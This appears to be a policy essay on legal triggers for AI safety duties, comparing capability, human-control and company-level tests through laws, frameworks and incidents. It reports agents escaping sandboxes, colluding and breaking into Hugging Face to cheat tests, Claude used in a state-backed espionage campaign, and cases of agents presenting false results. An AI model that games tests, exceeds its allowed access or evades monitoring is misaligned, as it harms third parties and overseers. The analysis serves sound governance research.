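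A defender of levels can accept all of this about the loop and still argue that it allows for degrees of control. Suppose an agent can issue 40 kinds of command. Its owner might require confirmation for all 40, for only the five that spend money or delete data, or for none. The risk differs in each case even though the loop is the same. Confirmation also varies, since one reviewer may have ten seconds and a one-line summary while another has an hour and the full record. Osmond and Jego's own definition of agentic AI includes the phrase "minimal human intervention", which implies that intervention is a matter of degree.

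The defender seems to be right that autonomy comes in degrees, but Osmond and Jego have found something better to inspect than a level of autonomy, namely the list of commands that an agent can run without confirmation. A level summarises many separate permissions, and two honest assessors could summarise them differently. An inspector can read the list of commands directly in the agent's configuration. However, Osmond and Jego go too far in treating a developer's written instructions to a model as a strict limit on what an agent does. A model can fail to follow its instructions, so only limits that other software enforces should count.

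### Who is responsible for an unsupervised agent

A human-control trigger also has to specify who bears the duty. The deployer is the obvious choice because it decides how closely to watch the agent, but British law on self-driving vehicles suggests a different answer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the manufacturer or software developer is criminally liable for how a vehicle drives itself, rather than the person in charge of it. Under a 2018 law, insurers pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

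Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by Soder, Smakman and co-authors, applies the same principle to AI agents. It sorts them into five levels by the breadth of their tasks, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and their access to the outside world. At levels 1 to 3, the user is clearly in charge and would usually be liable for harm. At levels 4 and 5, developers would bear more of the liability. The brief counts everyone who built the model or the software around it as a developer and would often hold them jointly responsible, so a victim would not have to work out which of them made the mistake.

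The level could also affect how much a victim has to prove. Normally the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care, but not under strict liability, which courts usually keep for abnormally dangerous activities. Interface suggests that level 5 agents might be dangerous enough to qualify, and that level 4 agents might too, depending on checks such as approval for payments. Developers would then have a financial reason to build agents that stop and ask for approval.

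Soder, Smakman and co-authors recognise that if less control always meant less liability, users could hand everything to a level 5 agent and expect somebody else to pay for the damage. They would therefore keep users responsible for choosing an agent with care and overseeing it as far as they can. The comparison with vehicles also has a gap, because British regulators must authorise a self-driving vehicle before anyone uses it on the road, but nobody has to authorise an AI agent. The 2024 Act was also too new when the brief was written for anyone to know whether its incentives work.

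Liability offers limited help against catastrophes, because no developer or insurer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. But the principle can also apply to duties owed before any harm occurs. A deployer who removes the last approval step could owe the first duties, such as limiting what the agent can reach, while the developer owes the duties that depend on knowing how the model behaves. Reed and colleagues similarly recommend keeping the business that uses an agent as the main responsible party, while also holding suppliers responsible according to what each knew, controlled and could have prevented.

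### Legal tests of human involvement

Several rules already use human involvement as a trigger, mostly to protect people from unfair decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can rely on exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent, but must then usually offer human review.

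The word "solely" makes this a human-control trigger. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk category, Article 22 seems to cover only decisions in which no person takes part. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the article more broadly, ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person approve the decision at the end. Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, changed the test in 2025 to whether there is "no meaningful human involvement".

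California's test is more detailed. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology cover tools that replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A tool substantially replaces it when a business uses the tool's output to make a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. From January 2027, businesses that use these tools for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must tell people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

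An inspector could check most of these conditions from training records and job descriptions. But a reviewer could meet every condition and still accept the machine's output every time. The experiments on human approval discussed later suggest how much this matters.

The exemptions in Article 6(3) of the AI Act depend on how small a part the machine plays. A system in one of the listed uses is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". One exemption covers tools that look for patterns in past decisions, and another covers tools that improve "the result of a previously completed human activity", such as software that polishes a document somebody has already written. A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever role humans have.

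The existing rule closest to catastrophic risk is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Meeting this definition triggers a special review for most weapons, in which senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including certain weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks while an operator supervises them. The directive also imposes a general duty, covering semi-autonomous weapons as well, to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

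These rules all apply only to serious matters. The GDPR and California's regulations cover important decisions about people, and the directive covers weapons. None of them would cover an unsupervised agent that can use only a calculator. A human-control trigger for AI agents in general would have no such limit unless its drafters added one.

### Agents under the EU AI Act

An agent that runs a company's purchasing or maintains its software makes thousands of small choices, and few are the kind of decision about a person that Article 22 was written for. Gardhouse and colleagues say the AI Act also fits agents poorly, because its high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, and people can use a general-purpose agent for almost anything. They cite a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines,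 a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material suggests such uses.

The Act also gives the weaker oversight duty to the deployer, the company that decides whether anybody watches the agent. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and may leave some of the oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, monitor it and suspend it if serious risks appear. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, these duties do not clearly oblige a deployer to put the provider's oversight measures in place.

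For the most capable models, the Act relies on a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance. The code names loss of control as a risk that every such developer must assess, and lists a lack of human oversight among the possible causes. Gardhouse and colleagues found little in it about what a developer should do to keep an agent under control, such as how to build an emergency stop.

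These gaps support the case for a trigger that applies at deployment and takes account of how the agent runs. But Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can oversee agents in the way the Act assumes. Agents may work too fast for anyone to follow, and a stop button helps only if somebody knows when to press it. Some actions, such as a completed bank transfer, may be impossible to undo. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for buying an agent. If these doubts are justified, a rule that exempts supervised agents could reward companies for supervision that does not work.

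Two recent documents still put human control first. Singapore's 2020 AI framework had a category for systems with "no human oversight over the execution of decisions", as Osmond and Jego quote it. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate, voluntary framework for agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before deployment, and to choose checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions.

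In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported on it that month. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft expects every model it covers to be under human control. It does not use a lack of control to decide which models should be subject to extra obligations.

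### Human oversight in frontier AI laws

American laws on the most advanced models use human control differently, to help define the harms they are meant to prevent. The wording began with California's SB 1047, a bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. An early version, described in a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, counted damage of $500 million or more if a model had "autonomously" done something that would be a crime for a person. In the version the legislature passed, the model had to have acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*).

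SB 53, which California enacted a year later, narrowed the wording again. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

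New York now uses the same definition as California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original already had a category for autonomous conduct, and the amendment reworded it to match California's (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The new text, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), has the same phrase about human oversight.

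In both states, human control matters only for developers the law already covers based on compute. The hospital's maintenance agent runs on a weak model, so the model's developer would have no duties for that model under either law, even if the agent ran unsupervised and patients died. California encourages but does not require reports of critical safety incidents involving such models.

In California, the wording about oversight helps determine which risks a large developer's safety framework must address and what counts as a critical safety incident. The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Such deception can count even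 if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The wording may also leave out some serious misuse. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a power grid and causes $2 billion of damage. The attack fits the definition if the criminal leaves the model to run unsupervised, but on a literal reading it does not if the criminal approves every step, because a human has then supervised the model throughout. A court might decide that only supervision by someone responsible is "meaningful", but the law does not specify whose oversight it means. SB 1047 avoided this problem by covering cyberattacks on critical infrastructure separately, whether or not anybody supervised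 the model.

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" oversight also makes the category smaller. An agent whose owner reads its log once a week clearly acts under limited oversight, but the owner could argue that the weekly reading is meaningful. California's privacy regulations, which took effect in the same month as SB 53, list what a reviewer must know, examine and be able to change. SB 53 has no such list, so developers have to decide whether a weekly reading counts as meaningful oversight.

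## The case for using both measures, or neither

California's SB 53 already uses both measures, but for different purposes. Training compute determines which developers the law covers, and human oversight helps define the harms they must plan for. A combined trigger would use capability and human control together to decide who owes safety duties. An AND rule would cover only systems that are both highly capable and loosely supervised, while an OR rule would cover any system that meets either condition.

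The two imaginary systems described earlier, the strong chat system and the hospital's maintenance agent, each meet only one of the conditions, so an OR rule would cover both and an AND rule would cover neither. If the hospital group put the strong model in charge of its servers, the new agent would meet both conditions, and the group would have new duties under the AND rule from the day of the change.

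Loss of control requires both ability and freedom to act, so a law aimed at it could reasonably apply only to systems that meet both triggers. Misuse depends mainly on ability, and accidents like the deletion of patients' records depend mainly on freedom. A law meant to prevent all three would need to cover systems that meet either trigger, or set a separate trigger for each harm.

An AND rule also needs information from two parties, since the developer has the test results and the deployer knows who is supervising the system. A law could require developers to publish each model's capability level, so that the hospital group could look it up before switching off an approval step.

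### What each rule catches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 dangerous systems and 10,000 harmless ones. A capability test misses 30% of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. A human-control test misses 40% and wrongly flags 10%. Suppose also that a mistake on one test makes a mistake on the other no more or less likely.

The AND rule catches a dangerous system only if both tests catch it, so it catches 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of them. The OR rule misses a dangerous system only if both tests miss it, so it misses 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% and catches 88%. The AND rule flags 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of harmless systems. The OR rule flags 28% of them, because only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% pass both tests.

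| Rule | Dangerous systems caught, out of 100 | Harmless systems flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test alone | 70 | 2,000 |
| Control test alone | 60 | 1,000 |
| AND | 42 | 200 |
| OR | 88 | 2,800 |

Switching from AND to OR catches 46 more dangerous systems and flags 2,600 more harmless ones, or about 57 for each extra dangerous system. That may be a reasonable burden if the duty is to send the government a short notice, but a heavy one if it is months of testing. A lawmaker could therefore use the OR rule for light duties and the AND rule for demanding ones. But the AND rule misses more than half of the dangerous systems. Some of those could be chat systems able to help someone make a pathogen, and they need demanding safeguards no matter how closely a person reads their answers.

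The results change if the errors are correlated. In the worst case for the OR rule, the 30 dangerous systems that the capability test misses are all among the 40 that the control test misses. The OR rule then catches 70, no more than the capability test alone, while the AND rule catches 60. If the tests never miss the same dangerous system, the OR rule catches all 100 and the AND rule only 30. The number of false alarms also depends on overlap. If the false alarms overlap as much as possible, the OR rule flags 2,000 harmless systems and the AND rule 1,000. If they never overlap, the OR rule flags 3,000 and the AND rule none.

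Nobody knows how often the two tests would miss the same systems. The chat system and the maintenance agent suggest little overlap, since each test catches the system that the other misses. But a careless company might both test its models badly and exaggerate how well it supervises them, and then the same systems would get past both tests. A regulator could reduce this overlap by using separate evidence for each test, such as results from outside testers for capability and the agent's own logs for control.

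### Capability as a limit on autonomy

A combined rule can also be graded, so that a system's capability affects how much autonomy it may have. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework of this kind developed by the oil company ExxonMobil. Each system receives a capability level from C1 to C5 and a permitted autonomy level from A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Permitted autonomy: what it may do |
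|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out single tasks when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people make decisions | Give advice, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Act under supervision, if a person approves the action or the company can reverse it or limit the harm |
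| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Work within limits that people set beforehand, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitoring it and adapting | Make and carry out decisions within set policies, without human intervention |

A reviewer begins with the system's capability, which limits its permitted autonomy. A C3 system can have A3 at most. The reviewer then uses the company's existing risk questionnaires to judge whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible damage, whether anyone could undo the system's actions, and who would be accountable for them. If the risk is too high, the system gets a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before anyone can use it.

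Whether an action can be undone depends on the job. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant with a coding agent that saves its changes in a version-control system, where an engineer can restore the earlier version.

One of their two examples is an agent that finds and repairs gaps in a large data platform, which includes live readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and divides it among four specialised agents. One might locate the gap and another might read the logs to find the cause, before the system starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialised agent is only C3 on its own, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because together the agents can pursue a goal through several stages. A regulator that tested each agent separately would have underestimated the whole system.

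ExxonMobil nevertheless holds the system to A3. An unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on the platform, so a person approves important actions and can reverse them. The company considered A3 safe enough because staff can check the system's results against reliable records. The company could also lower the system to A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and would not need to reassess its capability to do so.

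The other example is a system that helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It is rated C3 but held to A2, so it can only give advice. Nobody can easily check its conclusions against an independent record, and wrongly sized equipment can't be swapped once it is down a well.

Capability triggers usually leave less capable systems alone, but ExxonMobil's ceiling restricts their freedom, because an agent that cannot plan well should not act unsupervised. The ceiling would help with the hospital's maintenance agent. If reviewers rated it C3, it could act only under supervision or where its mistakes were limited or reversible, so it could not delete the only copy of a file overnight.

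The framework offers less protection against misuse. It lowers risk by giving people more control, which works when those people are employees trying to do their jobs properly. It would not help if a terrorist asked a chat system for advice, because the terrorist would already have full control of the system.

The two examples show that reviewers can apply the framework, but not that it prevents accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much reviewers' judgments differ and how well the levels work across more applications. A regulator could turn the framework into a legal trigger by attaching duties to certain combinations, such as C4 with A4. The regulator would also need someone outside the company to check the ratings, because the company decides how much freedom an agent gets and saves money by giving it more.

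### Tracking gradual change

A rating can go out of date even if nobody changes a setting. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, give the example of credit-scoring algorithms that lenders classed as tools to support human decisions. Reviewers deferred to the scores more and more, until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions, although their official role had not changed.

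Engin and Hand propose tracking each system along three dimensions: who makes the decisions, how independently the system operates, and how responsibility for the results is divided. Overseers would ask where a system stands on each dimension and which way it is moving. They would also watch for thresholds, such as the point at which people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. An organisation that saw this coming could plan its sampling instead of letting the checks lapse.

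They would keep legal categories but base them on these measurements. Doctors use body mass index this way, dividing a continuous measure with cut-offs at 25 for overweight and 30 for obese. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off as the economy changes. A regulator could likewise lower a cut-off for AI agents without redefining the underlying measure.

Suppose a bank's loan officers overrule 8% of an algorithm's recommendations in January and 1% in December. A trigger tied to that rate would detect the change, while one tied to the officers' job descriptions would not. But the officers might overrule the algorithm less often because it has improved, so a regulator would need to examine some decisions before concluding that control had weakened.

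Engin and Hand do not include capability among their three dimensions, but they leave room for others, and adding capability would produce a combined trigger. They also warn that rules that change too quickly create uncertainty and may respond to noise in the measurements. This matters more for a legal trigger than for a company's internal monitoring, because a hospital needs to know today whether the law covers its agent. A few fixed thresholds, reviewed every year or so, would probably capture most of the benefit.

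### Human control over AI research

AI companies now use agents to help build their next models, which raises the question of how much people still direct that work. In September 2026, days after Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

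The research measure distinguishes AI that works alongside people from AI that leads the research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the worry as a shift towards AI making the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Anthropic put the share of its research led by AI at 26% in August 2026.

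The oversight measure concerns the company's ability to watch what agents do on its own systems and to intervene. Wheatley notes that agents now delegate dozens of tasks to other agents. A single instruction can therefore set off more activity than the person who gave it can follow. Computing power is less directly connected to human control, but Anthropic considers it one of the easiest inputs to verify.

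The share of research led by AI already combines capability and permitted autonomy, because AI can lead a project only if it is good enough and the company lets it. If Anthropic required a person to choose every experiment, the share would fall even though its models were just as capable.

A law could combine the research and oversight measures. For example, it could require an independent audit once AI led 50% of a company's research, or 30% if staff could not promptly stop most of the agents' actions (these percentages are illustrative). The think tank IFP proposes a similar if-then rule. Policymakers would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, for instance into spreading existing AI more widely. *Measuring model capabilities for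 pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another proposal, under which developers would stop at agreed limits on pretraining loss until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

Any such threshold would have to be low enough to leave time to respond. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Extrapolations from a short trend are unreliable, but if this one is roughly right, a company that crossed the 50% line would have only months to arrange an audit before the situation changed again.

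Companies might also interpret "led" differently, with one counting a project as led by AI and another counting the same project as led by the manager who signed it off. Anthropic has published its methods so other developers can use them, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors.

### What METR could establish

One outside evaluation has already tested how well a company's progress can be measured. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team examined test results for released and unreleased models and data on training compute and staffing. The team also read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

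METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how the tests are analysed. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so Lorica cautions that it may be of little use for judging messier work.

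This uncertainty would make a legal trigger hard to apply. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at a doubling of the rate of progress, which is near the middle of METR's range. A regulator could not prove from this evidence that a company had crossed that threshold, but if the company had to prove that it had not, the duties would probably take effect. Who bears the burden of proof could therefore matter more than the exact number in the law.

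Readers of the report have disagreed about the result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In its separate review of the models from July, METR called this only plausible for that month.

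Researchers also disagree about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers who work faster need more computing power to test their ideas, so the company has a reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI and compute means the computing power used for research. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles.

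Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is included, and sees this as a reason to restrict compute for research. But Anthropic might not have bought all of that compute if AI had not made its researchers faster, so some of the compute's effect is arguably due to AI too. This dispute may not affect whether Anthropic meets its own threshold, because the policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

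Outsiders cannot settle these questions because much of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting what happens next.

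The company's reason is serious, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could help a less careful competitor. But a legal trigger would need evidence that a regulator or court could examine. A law could give a government body confidential access to it, as governments already have to many trade secrets, while the public gets a summary.

Surveying staff is not a good substitute. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that a survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's concerns included the sample size and question wording, and its previous research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

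### The case for entity triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour focusing regulation on whole companies rather than individual systems, using an entity trigger such as a high level of yearly spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from a company's conduct, not only from the properties of a particular model. For example, a developer might fail to stop a spy from stealing its research, or give an unreleased model too much access to the company's computers.

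Anthropic's acceleration supports this argument. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at the company's public models could still argue that the pace of progress had not really changed, apart from one jump. That is hard to argue once the internal models are included. A trigger that waited for a public release would have missed the models that mattered most, whereas an entity trigger would cover the company's internal work from the start.

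An entity trigger also removes one reason for a company to avoid testing for dangerous abilities, since a company that already owes duties because of its size gains less by not testing. Spending is easier to check than capability or human control because large companies keep accounts that auditors can inspect. A company can also usually predict months ahead whether its spending will exceed the threshold.

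The main objection to a pure entity trigger is that small firms would escape its obligations. A company with 30 employees might refine a published model until it could break into most hospital networks. The work might cost a few million dollars, far below any threshold designed for the largest developers. A capability test could identify the danger, but nobody would have to run one. Lowering the spending threshold to cover this company would also cover many harmless small firms, which the threshold is meant to spare.

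Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make this problem worse. If a large company publishes one, an entity trigger can require the company to test it first, but cannot cover the thousands of people who later download it and remove its safeguards, most of whom spend very little. If a small company publishes the model, there may be no duties at any stage. Capability triggers share part of this weakness, but they could at least require a small developer to test before publishing.

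Defenders of entity triggers can reply that the most advanced abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives society some time to prepare before smaller firms catch up. This reply is stronger for new abilities than for those that are already cheap to develop. It also does little to address the case of the hospital's maintenance agent, because the hospital group is not an AI developer and the agent's weak model may have come from a small developer.

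California and New York compromise by combining a revenue test with a compute threshold. Some combination like this seems hard to avoid. An entity trigger works well for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting its secrets and letting employees report dangers. But a company the size of Google has thousands of AI systems, and few of them need strong safeguards. Once the law covers a company, someone still has to decide which of its models need safeguards and which of its agents may run unsupervised, and those decisions depend on capability and human control.

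## Which trigger would have applied in recent incidents

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents deleted a customer's live data, did most of the work in a spying campaign, and broke into outside companies during tests by their developers. For each incident, the questions are whether each kind of trigger would have applied, whether it would have applied before the harm, and whether the duties would have fallen on someone able to prevent the harm.

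Which trigger would have applied depends on how a law words each one. Suppose the capability trigger covers models among the most capable of their time and places duties on the developer. Suppose the human-control trigger covers agents that can take important actions on real computer systems without a person's approval, and places duties on whoever runs the agent.

| Case | Trigger | Would it have applied? | Before the harm? | To someone able to prevent it? |
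|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign (2025) | Capability | Probably | Yes | Partly: Anthropic could detect misuse but not rule it out |
| | Human control | Probably not, because the attackers approved the main steps | – | No, because any duties would fall on the attackers |
| Attack on HAWK (2026) | Capability | Yes | No harm occurred | Yes, Anthropic |
| | Human control | No, because a researcher took part | – | – |
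| Breach of Hugging Face (2026) | Capability | Yes | Only if it did not wait for test results | Yes, OpenAI |
| | Human control | Yes, unless it exempted isolated tests | Yes | Yes, OpenAI |
| Anthropic's test incidents (2026) | Capability | Yes | Only if it did not wait for test results | Yes, Anthropic |
| | Human control | Yes, unless it exempted isolated tests | Yes | Yes, Anthropic and the company that built the tests |
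| Deleted database (2025) | Capability | Depends on the model | Yes, if at all | No, because the model's developer did not set the agent's permissions |
| | Human control | Yes, if it looked at permissions | Yes | Yes, Replit |
| Study of coding sessions (2026) | Capability | Depends on the model | Yes, if at all | Partly, through better training |
| | Human control | Often not, because a user was present | – | Partly, the user or employer |

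These answers concern hypothetical rules because several of the actual laws were not yet in force. California's SB 53 took effect after both 2025 incidents. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the EU could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed what had happened in their tests.

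The cases are also few, and most are public because a company chose to disclose them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which a large developer's agent did something its users did not want, escaped from a test or presented false results. None of the cases in the table was a catastrophe, so they can reveal gaps in a trigger but are weak evidence about whether it would prevent mass deaths.

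### When the person in control is the attacker

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

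Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords, and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

On Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, the attackers were approvers, at level 4. A human-control trigger that counted approval of the main steps as enough control would not have applied. A stricter trigger that required approval of every command would have applied, but its obligations would have fallen on the attackers, who were spies and would have ignored them.

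Closer supervision can make misuse worse. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, including passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The attackers' checks, which a hospital or bank would also want its staff to make when using an agent, made the campaign more effective.

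A capability trigger would have placed duties on Anthropic before the campaign began. Those duties might not have prevented the intrusions, because the attackers got around Claude's existing training against harmful behaviour by lying about who they were. But Anthropic, unlike the victims, could see how the group used Claude. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations. A duty to monitor for misuse would have fallen on the right company, even if monitoring only limited the damage.

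The threshold would also have had to be based on the right ability. The group relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download, and Anthropic concluded that the danger came from combining them at great speed. A test that measured only whether a model could discover unknown software flaws might have put this model below the threshold.

A human-control trigger could apply to the developer if it covered the product rather than each customer's use of it. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can run for hours with little human approval. A law could require any company that offers such a tool to monitor it for misuse. The developer would then have much the same duties as under a capability trigger, and they would cover use by honest customers as well as spies.

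People can also be closely involved in work that would be dangerous in other hands. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for an American standard, and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find a way to effectively halve its key strength, at a cost of about $100,000. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work of breaking a key from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

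The discovery harmed nobody, because no one had deployed HAWK. Its designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). A human-control trigger would not have applied, since a researcher took part and the model produced mathematics rather than acting on anyone's systems. It still would not have applied if HAWK had been protecting bank payments and the researcher had been a thief. Only a capability trigger would have required precautions, such as Anthropic controlling who could use the model for this kind of work.

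### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The tests ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the tests without many of the safeguards on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents tried to cheat on the tests by getting around the isolation, reaching the internet, and breaking into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

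Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour during the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised that it was outside their task and took part anyway, while OpenAI found others that refused. The figures are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

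An internal model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A capability trigger based on training compute, or on the capabilities the developer expected, could have applied before the tests began. A trigger based on test results would have applied too late, because the agents did the harm during a test meant to produce those results.

The human-control trigger would have applied from the start of the run, since nobody was approving the agents' actions. But a lawmaker might easily have exempted the run because it took place in what OpenAI believed was a sealed test environment. Even Feng and colleagues, who are generally wary of full autonomy, accept it in such environments. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. Whether a sandbox is secure depends on how capable the agents inside it are, so a regulator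 could not grant this exemption without considering capability too.

People also had the power to stop the agents, and they had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and investigators traced the activity to the tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the run was not required. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI took the affected system offline, made repairs, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July.

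A human-control trigger based only on whether someone could stop the agents would therefore not have applied. It would have needed to cover whether anyone was watching and had clear instructions about when to act.

The breach seems to have required both a very capable model and weak supervision. A much weaker model would probably not have escaped the sandbox. But OpenAI later found that, in the same type of test, running a model with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce how often it tried to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

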